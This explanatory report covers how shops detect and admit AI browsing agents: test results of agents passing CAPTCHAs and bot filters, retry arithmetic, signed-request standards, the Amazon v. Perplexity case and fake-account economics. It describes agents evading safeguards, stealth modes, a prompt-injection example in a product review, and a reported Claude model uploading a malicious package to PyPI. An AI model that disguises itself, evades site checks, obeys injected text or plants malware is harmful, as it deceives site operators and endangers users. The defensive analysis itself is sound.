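| Defence | Scripted tools that got through (of 6) | Agents that got through in at least one configuration (of 6) |
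|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away | 5 | 6 |
| Filter on the user-agent header | 5 | 6 |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 6 | 6 |
| Anubis (proof of work) | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (invisible scoring) | 3 | 5 |
| Turnstile (Cloudflare's invisible check) | 0 | 5 |
| Prosopo (puzzle) | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, header filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 3 |
| robots.txt, header filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's bot blocking | 0 | 5 |

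Turnstile and the Prosopo puzzle stopped every script. Anubis stopped the three scrapers, which can't run code on a page, but it didn't stop anything that controlled a real browser. Two agent products got past every defence, OpenClaw with both models the researchers tried and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. With Opus 4.5, Claude for Chrome found the right part of the Prosopo puzzle but failed to click on it.

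ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, was the only agent that Turnstile kept out in every configuration. Turnstile left it on the verification page indefinitely rather than openly refusing it. A shop that welcomed declared agents would therefore have lost the only one that declared itself, while admitting five that did not.

Features advertised as stealth often made agents easier to spot. reCAPTCHA v3 let Crawl4AI and BrowserUse through in their ordinary modes but stopped both in their stealth modes. Stealth settings change some of the details a browser reports, which may then contradict the rest. BrowserUse's stealth mode also connected from data-centre addresses with poor reputations. One exception was Cloudflare's bot blocking, which stopped Crawl4AI's ordinary mode but not its stealth modes.

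The test probably understates what a well-funded site can block. The researchers used free Cloudflare protection and the default settings of the two CAPTCHAs. They ran the scripts and several agents from university addresses with good reputations and found that Cloudflare's free blocking acted only on traffic from known data centres, so even scrapers that identified themselves got through. A scraper on a rented cloud server might well have been blocked. The table also shows only whether a tool ever got in, not how often, and a few visits per tool can't show what happens when an abuser makes thousands.

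Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five products that check visitors invisibly and found that some detected agents much better than others, though Roundtable sells one of the five.

### What extra tries are worth

Most sites let a visitor who fails a puzzle try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. So:

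- chance of passing within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves 40% of puzzles has a 78% chance of passing within three tries (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and GPT-5 solved 28%. Three tries would raise those rates to 94% and 63%.

Limiting tries per session does not change the average number of attempts an abuser needs for each pass. If an abuser solves each puzzle with probability *p* and stops after a pass or *k* failures, a session takes (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) ÷ *p* attempts on average. Dividing this by the chance of passing, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives 1 ÷ *p* attempts per pass. The limit raises the abuser's costs only if a new session requires buying something, such as a fresh network address. If that costs *s*, each pass costs an extra *s* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ). For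 a model with *p* = 0.4, that is 1.3*s* with three tries and 2.5*s* with one. A single try would also shut out about 1 in 15 people if they solve 93.3% of puzzles, so it is usually better to count failures against something that is expensive for abusers to replace.

The formula also assumes that failures are random, but a model may fail the same puzzle every time. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model that solved 70.5% of puzzles on the first try. The formula predicts that the model would solve 99.8% within five tries, but it solved only 86.0%.

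A model's chance of passing therefore depends partly on which puzzle the site shows after a failure. Suppose a model solves 80% of the puzzles in half of the types a site uses, and none in the other half. It passes within three tries 78% of the time if the site picks a type at random for each try, but just under 50% of the time if the site keeps repeating the type the model failed. However, repeating the type also blocks people who can't do that type of puzzle.

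### How quickly models caught up

In May 2025, interactive puzzles still separated people from agents fairly well. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 225 puzzles of 20 types, leaving out distorted text because simple programs could already read it. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40%.

By the end of that year, whether a model passed depended mostly on the type of puzzle. *COGNITION* tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types from a later release of the same collection. The models averaged above 40% on eleven types, including picking out an animal and matching objects. The paper calls these types broken because a few tries are usually enough to pass. On six types the models averaged below 20% even with tailored instructions. They were poor at adding up dice, clicking icons in order and marking an exact point. GPT-5 often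 described the right place but gave coordinates somewhere else, in one case more than 700 pixels away.

GPT-5 cost less than 10 cents per pass on the broken CAPTCHA types. Ten cents is several times what human solvers charge, so the result doesn't show that models had become cheaper than people. The hard types cost ten to a hundred times as much as the broken ones.

*COGNITION* then rebuilt the animal puzzle so that the visitor had to click every visible eye of the animal, to within 15 pixels, instead of picking a tile. GPT-5 fell from over 95% to 0%, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 0%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 23.3%, which would give it a 55% chance of passing within three tries. Abusers can choose their model, so the protection a puzzle offers depends on how often the best model solves it.

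*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzles in simulated web pages. Some versions accepted an answer only if the clicks and drags that led to it also looked right, a simple form of the behavioural detection described above. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the plain puzzles, solving 90%, and it solved 62% on harder versions of five puzzle types. On the eight types that had a check on clicks and drags, its success rate was 88% without the check and 23.8% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under the check, with 45%.

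This advantage did not last. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng et al., 2026) tested newer models on nine types of process-checked puzzle from *HLL*. With the same control software, the success rate rose from 11.1% for GPT-5.4 to 66.7% for GPT-5.5, and from 38.9% for Opus 4.6 to 61.1% for Opus 4.8. By the retry formula, GPT-5.5 would pass within three tries 96% of the time. It had the right answer but failed the process check on only 13 of 90 tasks.

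GPT-5.5 passed between 26.7% and 80% of the tasks, depending on which software connected it to the page. A site that tests its puzzle against one agent product therefore learns little about how other products using the same model would do.

Cheap models are catching up as well. In *CaptchaArena*, training raised a small model's solve rate from 11.4% to 70.5%, slightly above the best of three commercial models (69.2%) but below the average of two human testers (94.1%). An abuser can run a model of this size without paying a commercial provider, which lowers *c*, and no provider can cut off access. Puzzle formats that stay the same for long are easier to train for. *COGNITION* recommends that sites vary the images and instructions, and watch for a sudden rise in pass rates or for solving times that become similar.

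Even a highly capable model can get badly stuck on a CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes an incident from an Anthropic security report, also covered in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), in which a leading Claude model kept doubting its answers to a simple odd-one-out puzzle until the puzzle expired. The model was trying to open an account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and spent hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript on the CAPTCHA, according to *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). It did upload a malicious package, so it evidently got an account in the end despite the long delay.

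### Harder puzzles or fewer of them

An operator whose puzzle has become too easy can replace it with a harder one. Hidden images are one option, because models are still poor at recognising them. *GestaltBench* (Pu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on pictures in which an animal, a word or a face can be seen only by looking at the picture as a whole. The best model recognised 29.7% of them, and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5 scored 15.6%, while GPT-5.1 scored 22.3%.

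However, the seven people in the test recognised only 66.4% of the set, so a shop that used all of it would fail about a third of its customers on the first try. Choosing the right type of challenge helps a lot. For phrases hidden in scenery, people scored 88.6% and the best model scored 17.5%. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion. The models also had only one try each and no tools, so a determined abuser might do better.

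These challenges are harder for some customers than for others. A blind customer can't do a picture puzzle. A 15-pixel target is hard to hit for someone whose hands shake, and a check on pointer movement may reject someone who uses only a keyboard. Older customers are more likely to have poor eyesight or unsteady hands. *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026) notes that people also struggle to tell apart distorted characters such as O and 0 or 6 and G.

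The human scores in these benchmarks don't show how many disabled or older customers a puzzle would exclude. In *CaptchaArena* they come from two annotators, and in *GestaltBench* from seven volunteers, with no separate results for disabled or older people. An operator should therefore test a new puzzle with these customers before using it. An audio version would help some of them, but abusers can choose it too, which weakens the check if they find the audio easier to solve.

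Alternatively, a site can keep the puzzle but show it less often. hCaptcha reports that most users of its paid tiers see no challenge. A shop could let everyone browse freely and challenge a visitor only after a trigger such as a run of failed logins or a burst of new accounts from one network. This spares most customers the puzzle and targets actions that abusers need to repeat many times. Each pass should cover only one action or a short burst, so that abusers can't solve one puzzle and reuse the pass for many attempts.

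For actions worth more to an abuser than a cent or two, the shop needs a check that a hired stranger can't pass. Step-up verification can require something that only the account's owner has, and proof of personhood can limit how many accounts one person opens. Running the check only before risky actions also suits delegated agents. Ana's assistant can find the shoes by itself and hand over to Ana when the shop needs to verify her. A puzzle on the front page would block the assistant before it had done anything risky.

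### Unpredictable responses and queues

A site can also vary how it responds to suspected bots. Lee and Elmore argue that always answering a bot with the same block lets its developer probe the defence and work out the rules. They call this the "Bot Antibiotic Problem". One of several new responses Cloudflare planned for late 2026 picks at random between blocking, challenging and allowing a suspected bot, so that its developer can't easily tell which change to the bot made a difference.

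Random responses slow an abuser's learning but let some abuse through by design. If the three responses are equally likely, a bot gets in without a challenge on one request in three and has a 70% chance of getting in at least once in three requests. That may be acceptable for price scraping, where the abuser needs thousands of pages, but not for payments, where one success is enough. For customers whom the site wrongly suspects, the page would also work only on some visits, which support staff would find hard to diagnose.

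Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth sends unauthorised bots into a maze of generated pages to waste their computing resources. A site can also show bots false prices or stock levels. If the site mistakes a shopper's AI assistant for a scraper, false prices do more harm than a block, because the shopper may act on them without knowing that anything went wrong.

For benign agents, Lee and Elmore propose a queue, which limits how many requests a site handles at once without refusing anyone. People tend to abandon slow pages, but an agent can wait, so a shop could protect its servers during a busy hour and still serve Ana's assistant a little later. A queue is less suitable for a limited shoe release, where a short delay can mean missing the sale. The site also has to decide which agents are benign before queuing them. A human customer queued by mistake has to wait, which is usually a smaller loss than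 being blocked.

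## Deciding which declared agents to admit

A site can ask agents to identify themselves, then write rules for the agents it knows and save detection for visitors that don't give a name. How well this works depends on how hard a name is to fake and how many agents give one.

### From robots.txt to address lists

robots.txt is a text file in which a site lists the pages it wants bots to leave alone. The site can address all bots or a particular one. According to Castle, a fraud-detection company, Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot also obeys a line asking it to pause between requests. But compliance is voluntary, and robots.txt stopped hardly any of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested. The file also can't make an exception for an agent that a customer has sent. A shop can mark its checkout as off limits to a named bot, but not as off limits unless Ana asked.

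Many bots identify themselves by a name in the user-agent header, which any other program can copy. Attackers have already run credential stuffing under a well-known agent's name, so relaxing login checks based on the name alone makes these attacks easier.

Some operators publish the network addresses their bots use. OpenAI and Perplexity do this for their main crawlers, so a site can check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot connects from one of OpenAI's addresses. An outsider can't easily fake the address, because the site would send its reply to OpenAI instead of the outsider.

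Address lists work best for crawlers that run on a company's own servers. The site must keep its copy of the list up to date, and an address may not show which of a company's products is visiting. A list doesn't help identify an agent in Ana's own browser, because it connects from her home. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards. In its *Web Bot Auth* proposal, Mark Nottingham argued that addresses, user-agent headers and reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name behind an address, all have deficiencies, and that the web needed cryptographic identity instead.

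### How a site checks a signed request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a signature. The current draft, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), defines where an operator publishes its keys and how a site finds them. If the company behind Ana's assistant adopted it, a request for a page of trail shoes would go as follows:

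1. The company creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a key directory, a file at a standard location on its own domain.
2. The assistant's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. In a request from OpenAI's agent that Castle reproduces, these are the site's domain, the method (such as GET or POST), the page's path and the header that names the agent.
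3. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and the key's ID, and signs all of this with the private key.
4. The request carries three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the operator's web address, Signature-Input lists the signed parts with the times and the key's ID, and Signature contains the signature.
5. The shop's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that sits in front of it, fetches the public key from the directory or uses a saved copy.
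6. The server assembles the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed the path or the expiry time, the text is different and the check fails. The server also rejects a signature that has expired.

An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't sign a new request. If it obtained a signed request, it could reuse the signature only for the same page on the same site, and only until the signature expires. The site can prevent this reuse by rejecting any signature it has seen before.

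The signature in Castle's example doesn't cover the body of the request, which carries the contents of a form, so it would still be valid if someone had altered the delivery address. Ordinary web encryption prevents outsiders from altering the request in transit, but a shop that wants proof of exactly what the agent sent needs a signature that covers the body too.

Signing is simplest for agents in the cloud, where the private key can stay on the operator's servers. If an operator put the same key in a program that runs on customers' laptops, somebody would probably extract it, and then anyone could sign as that operator. An agent in a customer's browser would therefore need its own key or a signature from the operator's server.

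The standard is unfinished. The IETF working group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operating advice in August, according to its charter, *Web Bot Auth*. The group's draft began as a proposal by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). According to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group published its first official version on September 1, when the work was more than four months behind schedule. Sites can already check signatures, but they should expect details to change.

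### Four questions about an agent

A site may want to know four things about an agent, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Answer for Ana's assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which operator runs it? | The company that makes the assistant | A valid signature |
| Which user does it act for? | Ana | A login to Ana's account, backed by a check that only Ana can pass |
| What did that user authorise? | One pair of trail shoes for under $100 | Ana's confirmation of this order |
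| Is the purpose benign? | Yes, she wants to wear them | What the agent does during the visit, and the account's history |

A signature answers only the first question. The IETF charter deliberately leaves the rest out of scope, excluding work on authenticating the end user, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and rating bots' reputations. If a thief gave Ana's stolen password to the same assistant, the thief's requests would carry signatures as valid as hers. Castle similarly points out that one person could use OpenAI's agent for an ordinary checkout and another could use it to guess passwords.

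Answering the second question doesn't settle the third. Ana may have asked her assistant only to check a delivery date, and it may have misunderstood and ordered another pair. Her authorisation also doesn't prove that the purpose is benign, because she could send the assistant to claim a refund she isn't owed.

An outsider can also change an agent's purpose during a visit through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. For example, the outsider might hide a line in a product review instructing the assistant to send the shoes to a different address. The signature would still be valid and the account would still be Ana's, so the shop needs a separate check on the new address.

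### How few agents identify themselves

Lagonsin reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data for July to September 2026 carried no verified identity. If the verified sessions were the signed ones, a rule of admitting only signed agents would be hardly better than refusing every agent. Out of every 100 agent sessions, of which Arkose judged about 77 legitimate, the rule would refuse about 76 legitimate ones and at most 23 others.

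Agent operators have a reason not to sign requests, because a site can more easily block an agent it recognises. In a test by Fayolle and colleagues, Turnstile blocked the only agent that signed its requests. Castle compared four agents in an early, undated test, and only OpenAI's identified itself. Two of the others, Browserbase and Skyvern, advertised stealth as a feature.

A site that wants more agents to sign their requests should reward the ones that do, for example with a higher rate limit or fewer challenges. It also has to make sure its own bot protection doesn't block them first.

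An agent that hides isn't necessarily hostile. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because Instinct uses techniques that Arkose associates with abusers. But Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack, nor any from Meta's Muse. A shop that refused every session rated medium or high would have turned away nearly all of Instinct's sessions without stopping any known attack from Instinct.

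These are a vendor's own ratings. They cover only one quarter, and most of that quarter's Muse traffic came in September. Fraud can take weeks to surface, for example if a cardholder doesn't notice it until they read a statement, so zero attacks this early doesn't rule out rare ones.

### Registries and the companies that run them

A site that can check signatures still has to decide which operators to trust. A registry saves it from researching each one. Cloudflare's BotBase is a directory of known bots and agents, including badly behaved ones, which its predecessor left out. Lee and Elmore give two conditions for the status "Verified": the bot declares itself honestly, and it doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. Cloudflare tracks how listed bots behave on its network and removes the status from any that break these conditions. Those bots should then no longer get in easily.

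A signature can help with the first condition, but the second depends on Cloudflare's judgement. Lee and Elmore don't say how much abuse would make a bot lose its status or how its operator can appeal. The status also describes the operator's general conduct. An assistant probably wouldn't lose it over one thief among a million customers, so "Verified" is little evidence about a particular visit. And if the assistant did lose the status, Ana might be locked out because of what other customers had done.

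Registries could make a few infrastructure companies the gatekeepers of the web. Cloudflare employs an author of the signing draft, runs a registry and filters traffic for a large number of sites. If it declined to verify a new agent, the agent might lose access to many shops whose owners had never considered whether to admit it. A large operator could negotiate with Cloudflare, but a student or a two-person company would find that harder. The IETF charter commits the working group to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks" and to addressing the standard's effects on the openness of the web.

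The protocol itself has no gatekeeper, because an operator can publish its key on its own domain without asking anyone, and any site can fetch the key and decide whether to admit the agent. Several registries could also compete. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an individual proposal that the IETF working group hasn't adopted, defines a common format for describing agents, which would make it easier for an operator to appear in more than one registry.

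This reply is convincing for a site that writes its own rules. But most small shops will probably keep their provider's default, so in practice the provider will decide which agents to admit. An operator can limit the provider's control by choosing one that allows overrides of the registry for individual agents, and by occasionally checking which agents the default has blocked.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and rate-limit the wanted ones, without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy better than a signature that names the operator. But a site would still need the operator's name to complain about an agent or make a contract with the company behind it.

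### Amazon v. Perplexity

A site that knows exactly whose agent is visiting may still face a customer who insists on using it. The main US court case on this is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company. Amazon first objected in November 2024, when it found that Perplexity's subscribers could buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's allegation that Perplexity agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms, then broke the agreement.

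In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop in the user's own account. Comet runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Comet's user-agent header didn't show when the assistant was active, which made it hard for Amazon to block the assistant without blocking ordinary shoppers.

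Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of passing its Comet browser off as Google Chrome in a letter dated October 31, 2025, and said that all agents in its store must act transparently. Amazon sued a few days later. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon publicly compared Perplexity's conduct to trespass, while Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of threatening users' freedom of choice. Both companies had commercial reasons for their positions, since Amazon had launched its own AI agents that year.

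Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, who had described the case as a close call, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the court found that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account on a site that forbids it, even with the user's permission.

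Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17 that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put the order on hold.

The central issue in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that the user had. It said that no Perplexity computer ever connected to Amazon's, and that the assistant was software that did what the user wanted, much like Apple's Safari browser when it fills in an address at checkout. Amazon answered that Safari doesn't navigate a store on its own. It said the assistant acted autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, which made Perplexity responsible for the access. Amazon cited an earlier case in which the same court had held a company liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook, with its users' help, after Facebook told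 it to stop.

Civil liberties groups opposed Amazon's reading of the law. In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), they warned that this reading would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

On August 4, three judges lifted the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the user accesses Amazon and the assistant is the user's tool. Smith considered the earlier Facebook case a poor guide because the court there had assumed that access occurred without examining the question. Smith also noted that the Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts should resolve real ambiguity against liability. If Perplexity had violated the Act, customers who used the assistant might have become accomplices to a federal crime.

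The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws, given the evidence so far. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, or if new evidence showed that it controlled the assistant more closely. The opinion doesn't require sites to admit agents, and it states that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The reasoning may not protect every kind of agent either. It relied on Comet running on the user's machine and Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon directly. An agent in a cloud browser, such as Muse, connects from computers that its operator runs or rents. A court could still treat the user as the one who accesses the site, but it would need a different argument.

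Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing in its petition that the ruling had weakened site owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

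The case then went back to the lower court. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. No court had ruled on those claims at that point.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated their Amazon customer terms. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them.

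A site that wants to refuse agents should say so in its terms and enforce the rule with its own technical controls, because the anti-hacking law may not help. A site that wants to admit some agents should state its conditions clearly, including whether agents must sign their requests.

### An access policy by action

A shop can ask an agent for more evidence as the possible harm grows. An agent needs hardly any to read a public page, so a signature is enough to earn a higher rate limit. Before an agent changes an account or pays, the shop needs answers to the second and third questions, and even a signed agent needs the owner's confirmation. For payment, the shop might instead accept a payment mandate, a signed record of what the customer agreed to buy.

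In the policy below, a signed agent has a valid signature from an operator the shop accepts. An unsigned agent is one the shop has detected or one that gives a name nobody can check. An impostor claims to come from a particular operator but fails a check that the operator's real agents pass. Most legitimate agents would currently count as unsigned, so the shop should test that column most carefully with real customers.

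The shop should also be slow to call a visitor an impostor, because an operator may let a key expire or sign requests from one product but not another. If all the traffic under an operator's name starts failing signature checks at the same moment, the operator has probably made a mistake, and the shop can treat its agents as unsigned until it has asked the operator.

The entries suit a shop that welcomes agents. A bank might block unsigned agents from accounts entirely. A shop selling cheap goods might let a signed agent repeat an earlier order to the same address without asking for confirmation.

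| Action | Signed agent | Unsigned agent | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public pages | Admit with a higher rate limit | Admit with the ordinary rate limit | Refuse |
| Sign in | Admit if the account's owner has approved this agent | Treat as a new device and ask the owner to confirm | Refuse, and watch the account for further attempts |
| Change the account | Ask the owner to confirm the change | Have the owner make the change in person | Refuse, and alert the owner |
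| Pay | Ask the owner to confirm the order, or accept a payment mandate | Hand the checkout over to the owner | Refuse, and review other recent orders on the account |

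## Stopping fake accounts at sign-up

Asking an account's owner to confirm an order protects a shop only if the owner is real. Account farmers open accounts in bulk under invented identities. If the shoe shop offers each new customer a $5 voucher, one farmer could collect thousands.

### How the trade works

An account farmer uses software to fill in the registration forms, usually from many network addresses. The farmer confirms each account with an email address or phone number bought from a specialist supplier. The account then spends weeks or months sitting idle or doing ordinary-looking things, such as following people and liking posts, so that the site comes to trust it. Finally, the farmer uses the account or sells it to a spammer or fraudster.

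For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied this trade by buying 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents per account, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day.

The accounts were a median of 31 days old when sold, and one seller's were 323 days old. Sellers advertised age as a benefit because Twitter needed stronger evidence to suspend an old account than a new one. Holding accounts before selling them was also fairly safe, since Twitter detected only 8% of those that stayed dormant after the researchers bought them.

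Sign-up checks slowed the sellers and raised their prices, but only a little. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the sellers' attempts failed, but they had enough network addresses to keep trying. The sellers earned at most $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts. Yet in a typical month, they had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam.

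Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* describes a later and much larger operation. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Its customers included Octo Tempest, which extorts money from companies. Microsoft puts Storm-1152's revenue in the millions of dollars, and $7.5 million would be one cent per account.

The fraud also kept legitimate users from signing up. According to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, a large customer received so many fake trial sign-ups in March 2023 that it blocked every new user with an Outlook or Hotmail address.

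In December 2023 Microsoft used a court order to seize the group's websites, and sign-up traffic fell by about 60%. That was close to the share of sign-ups Microsoft had judged abusive, which suggests most of the abuse stopped for a while. But the group came back with a new site for defeating CAPTCHAs, and Microsoft filed a second lawsuit in July 2024.

### What a phone number costs

A phone number is harder to get in bulk than an email address. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts and examined a sample of 300,000 more. The team's slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues), give prices of 8.5 to 50 cents per account.

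During the study, the market price of Google accounts fell by 30–40%. Sellers had found internet phone services that gave out free numbers, and at one point a single solved CAPTCHA could lead to 25 accounts. Google then blocked some of these numbers and allowed others to verify only one account each. The price recovered, although sellers soon began trying other phone services. A site can watch the market price of its own accounts, because a sudden fall may mean a sign-up check has stopped working.

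University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces a public index of what sellers charge to receive a verification text. The average price for the year to July 2025 varied widely by country:

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
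| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. A site benefits from those prices only if it requires a local number, because otherwise people creating fake accounts will buy the cheapest numbers from any country.

Sellers can also use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of sites. They recover the cost of the card on popular services such as Facebook, then sell its use on smaller ones at any price they can get. Passing the shoe shop's phone check may therefore cost a farmer very little, even if the SIM card was expensive. Accounts on the shop platform Shopify cost an average of 8 cents, compared with $1.02 for WhatsApp.

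These are advertised prices, and the averages give more weight to sellers with more stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*. A cheap verification may not work. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the numbers used physical SIMs or virtual ones, which platforms can often recognise. Even so, Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

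### Which step agents make cheaper

Agents could make it much cheaper to produce the ordinary-looking activity that fake accounts show between registration and sale. A script can like posts at random, but a believable comment used to require a person who had read the conversation. Agents would probably change registration itself less, because scripts could already fill in forms and an agent still needs a phone number.

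The cost of an account that lasts long enough to use is:

- cost per surviving account = (verification + days of activity × cost per day) ÷ share of accounts that survive

Suppose an account farmer keeps each fake account active for 30 days. A worker paid $2 an hour who spends five minutes a day on an account would cost $5 over that period, while an agent doing the same work for a cent a day would cost 30 cents.

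| Cost | Worker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 30 days of activity | $5.00 | $0.30 |
| Each account opened | $5.10 | $0.40 |
| Each surviving account, if half survive | $10.20 | $0.80 |

Only the verification price, the UK average in the Cambridge index, comes from market data. The wage, the time, the agent's cost and the survival rate are assumptions. The result depends most on the agent's cost. At 10 cents a day, each surviving account would cost $6.20, and above about 17 cents a day the worker would be cheaper. A survival rate of one half may be too high, since Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 accounts in the phone study within a month. If accounts were disabled at that rate, each surviving account would cost $1.25 with the agent, at its original assumed cost, and about $16 with the worker.

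Real accounts sell for far less than $10.20. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found a new Reddit account on sale for 9.3 cents and one registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. At those prices, nobody could have paid a worker to use the accounts every day, so the sellers probably left them idle or used a script.

Sellers appear to charge much more for an account's reputation than for its age. Another seller charged $15 for one post from an account at least two months old with 500 or more karma, the points that Reddit users earn when others like their posts. That price is for a post, not the account, so it isn't directly comparable with the other prices. But an account whose posts people have liked is evidently scarcer than one that is merely old, and agents could make such accounts cheaper to produce.

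A more expensive phone check would also help more against agents than against workers, because verification makes up 25% of the cost of opening and maintaining an account with an agent, but only 2% with a worker. If the shop could raise the price of verification to the Japanese level, the cost of a surviving account would roughly double to $19.86 for a farmer who uses workers. It would rise thirteenfold for a farmer who uses agents, from $0.80 to $10.46, which is slightly more than a worker-run account cost before the increase.

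### Are agents already farming accounts?

Most of the account farming that has been measured used older automation. The Twitter sellers used scripts years before language models could browse the web. Arkose Labs, which supplies Microsoft with CAPTCHAs, concluded that Storm-1152 used AI, partly because the group adapted so quickly to new defences. It also saw the group use AI models to imitate human behaviour and try to recruit AI engineers. This is evidence that machine learning was used to defeat checks, but not that language-model agents were opening and maintaining accounts.

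Arkose reported that 70.5% of registration sessions from July to September 2026 were fake-account attempts. Lagonsin cites this figure to show that attackers target the same pages that AI agents use, but doesn't specify whether it covers all registrations on Arkose's customers' sites or only automated ones. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of agents' registrations were fake, and a shop shouldn't assume that seven in ten of its own new customers are fake.

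Other sites report very different rates, partly because they measure different things. Microsoft found that at least 60% of its sign-ups were abusive while Storm-1152 was active. GitLab, which hosts software projects and also uses Arkose, expects its system to class fewer than 10% of users as high risk in normal operation.

HUMAN Security, another bot-protection vendor, provides more direct evidence in a report on attacks that happen after login. According to the summary in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, the number of these attacks in which "an agent created the account" rose by 89% in a year. But the summary doesn't clearly distinguish between "bot" and "agent", so some of the increase may come from scripts. It also doesn't give the number of such attacks before the increase.

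Two cases show that agents could do parts of account farming. The Claude model that struggled with PyPI's CAPTCHA evidently got its account, and the University of Cambridge cites a study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. Neither case shows an agent farming accounts from registration to sale. The cost example is therefore a reason to prepare, but a site should check its own data before assuming that agents have taken over account farming.

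### Finding accounts that belong together

An account farmer who opens thousands of accounts has to reuse resources such as phone numbers, even though each account may look harmless on its own. In the phone study, fewer than 30% of the numbers on abusive accounts were unique. Sellers also kept control of a number for less than an hour, compared with about a month for ordinary users.

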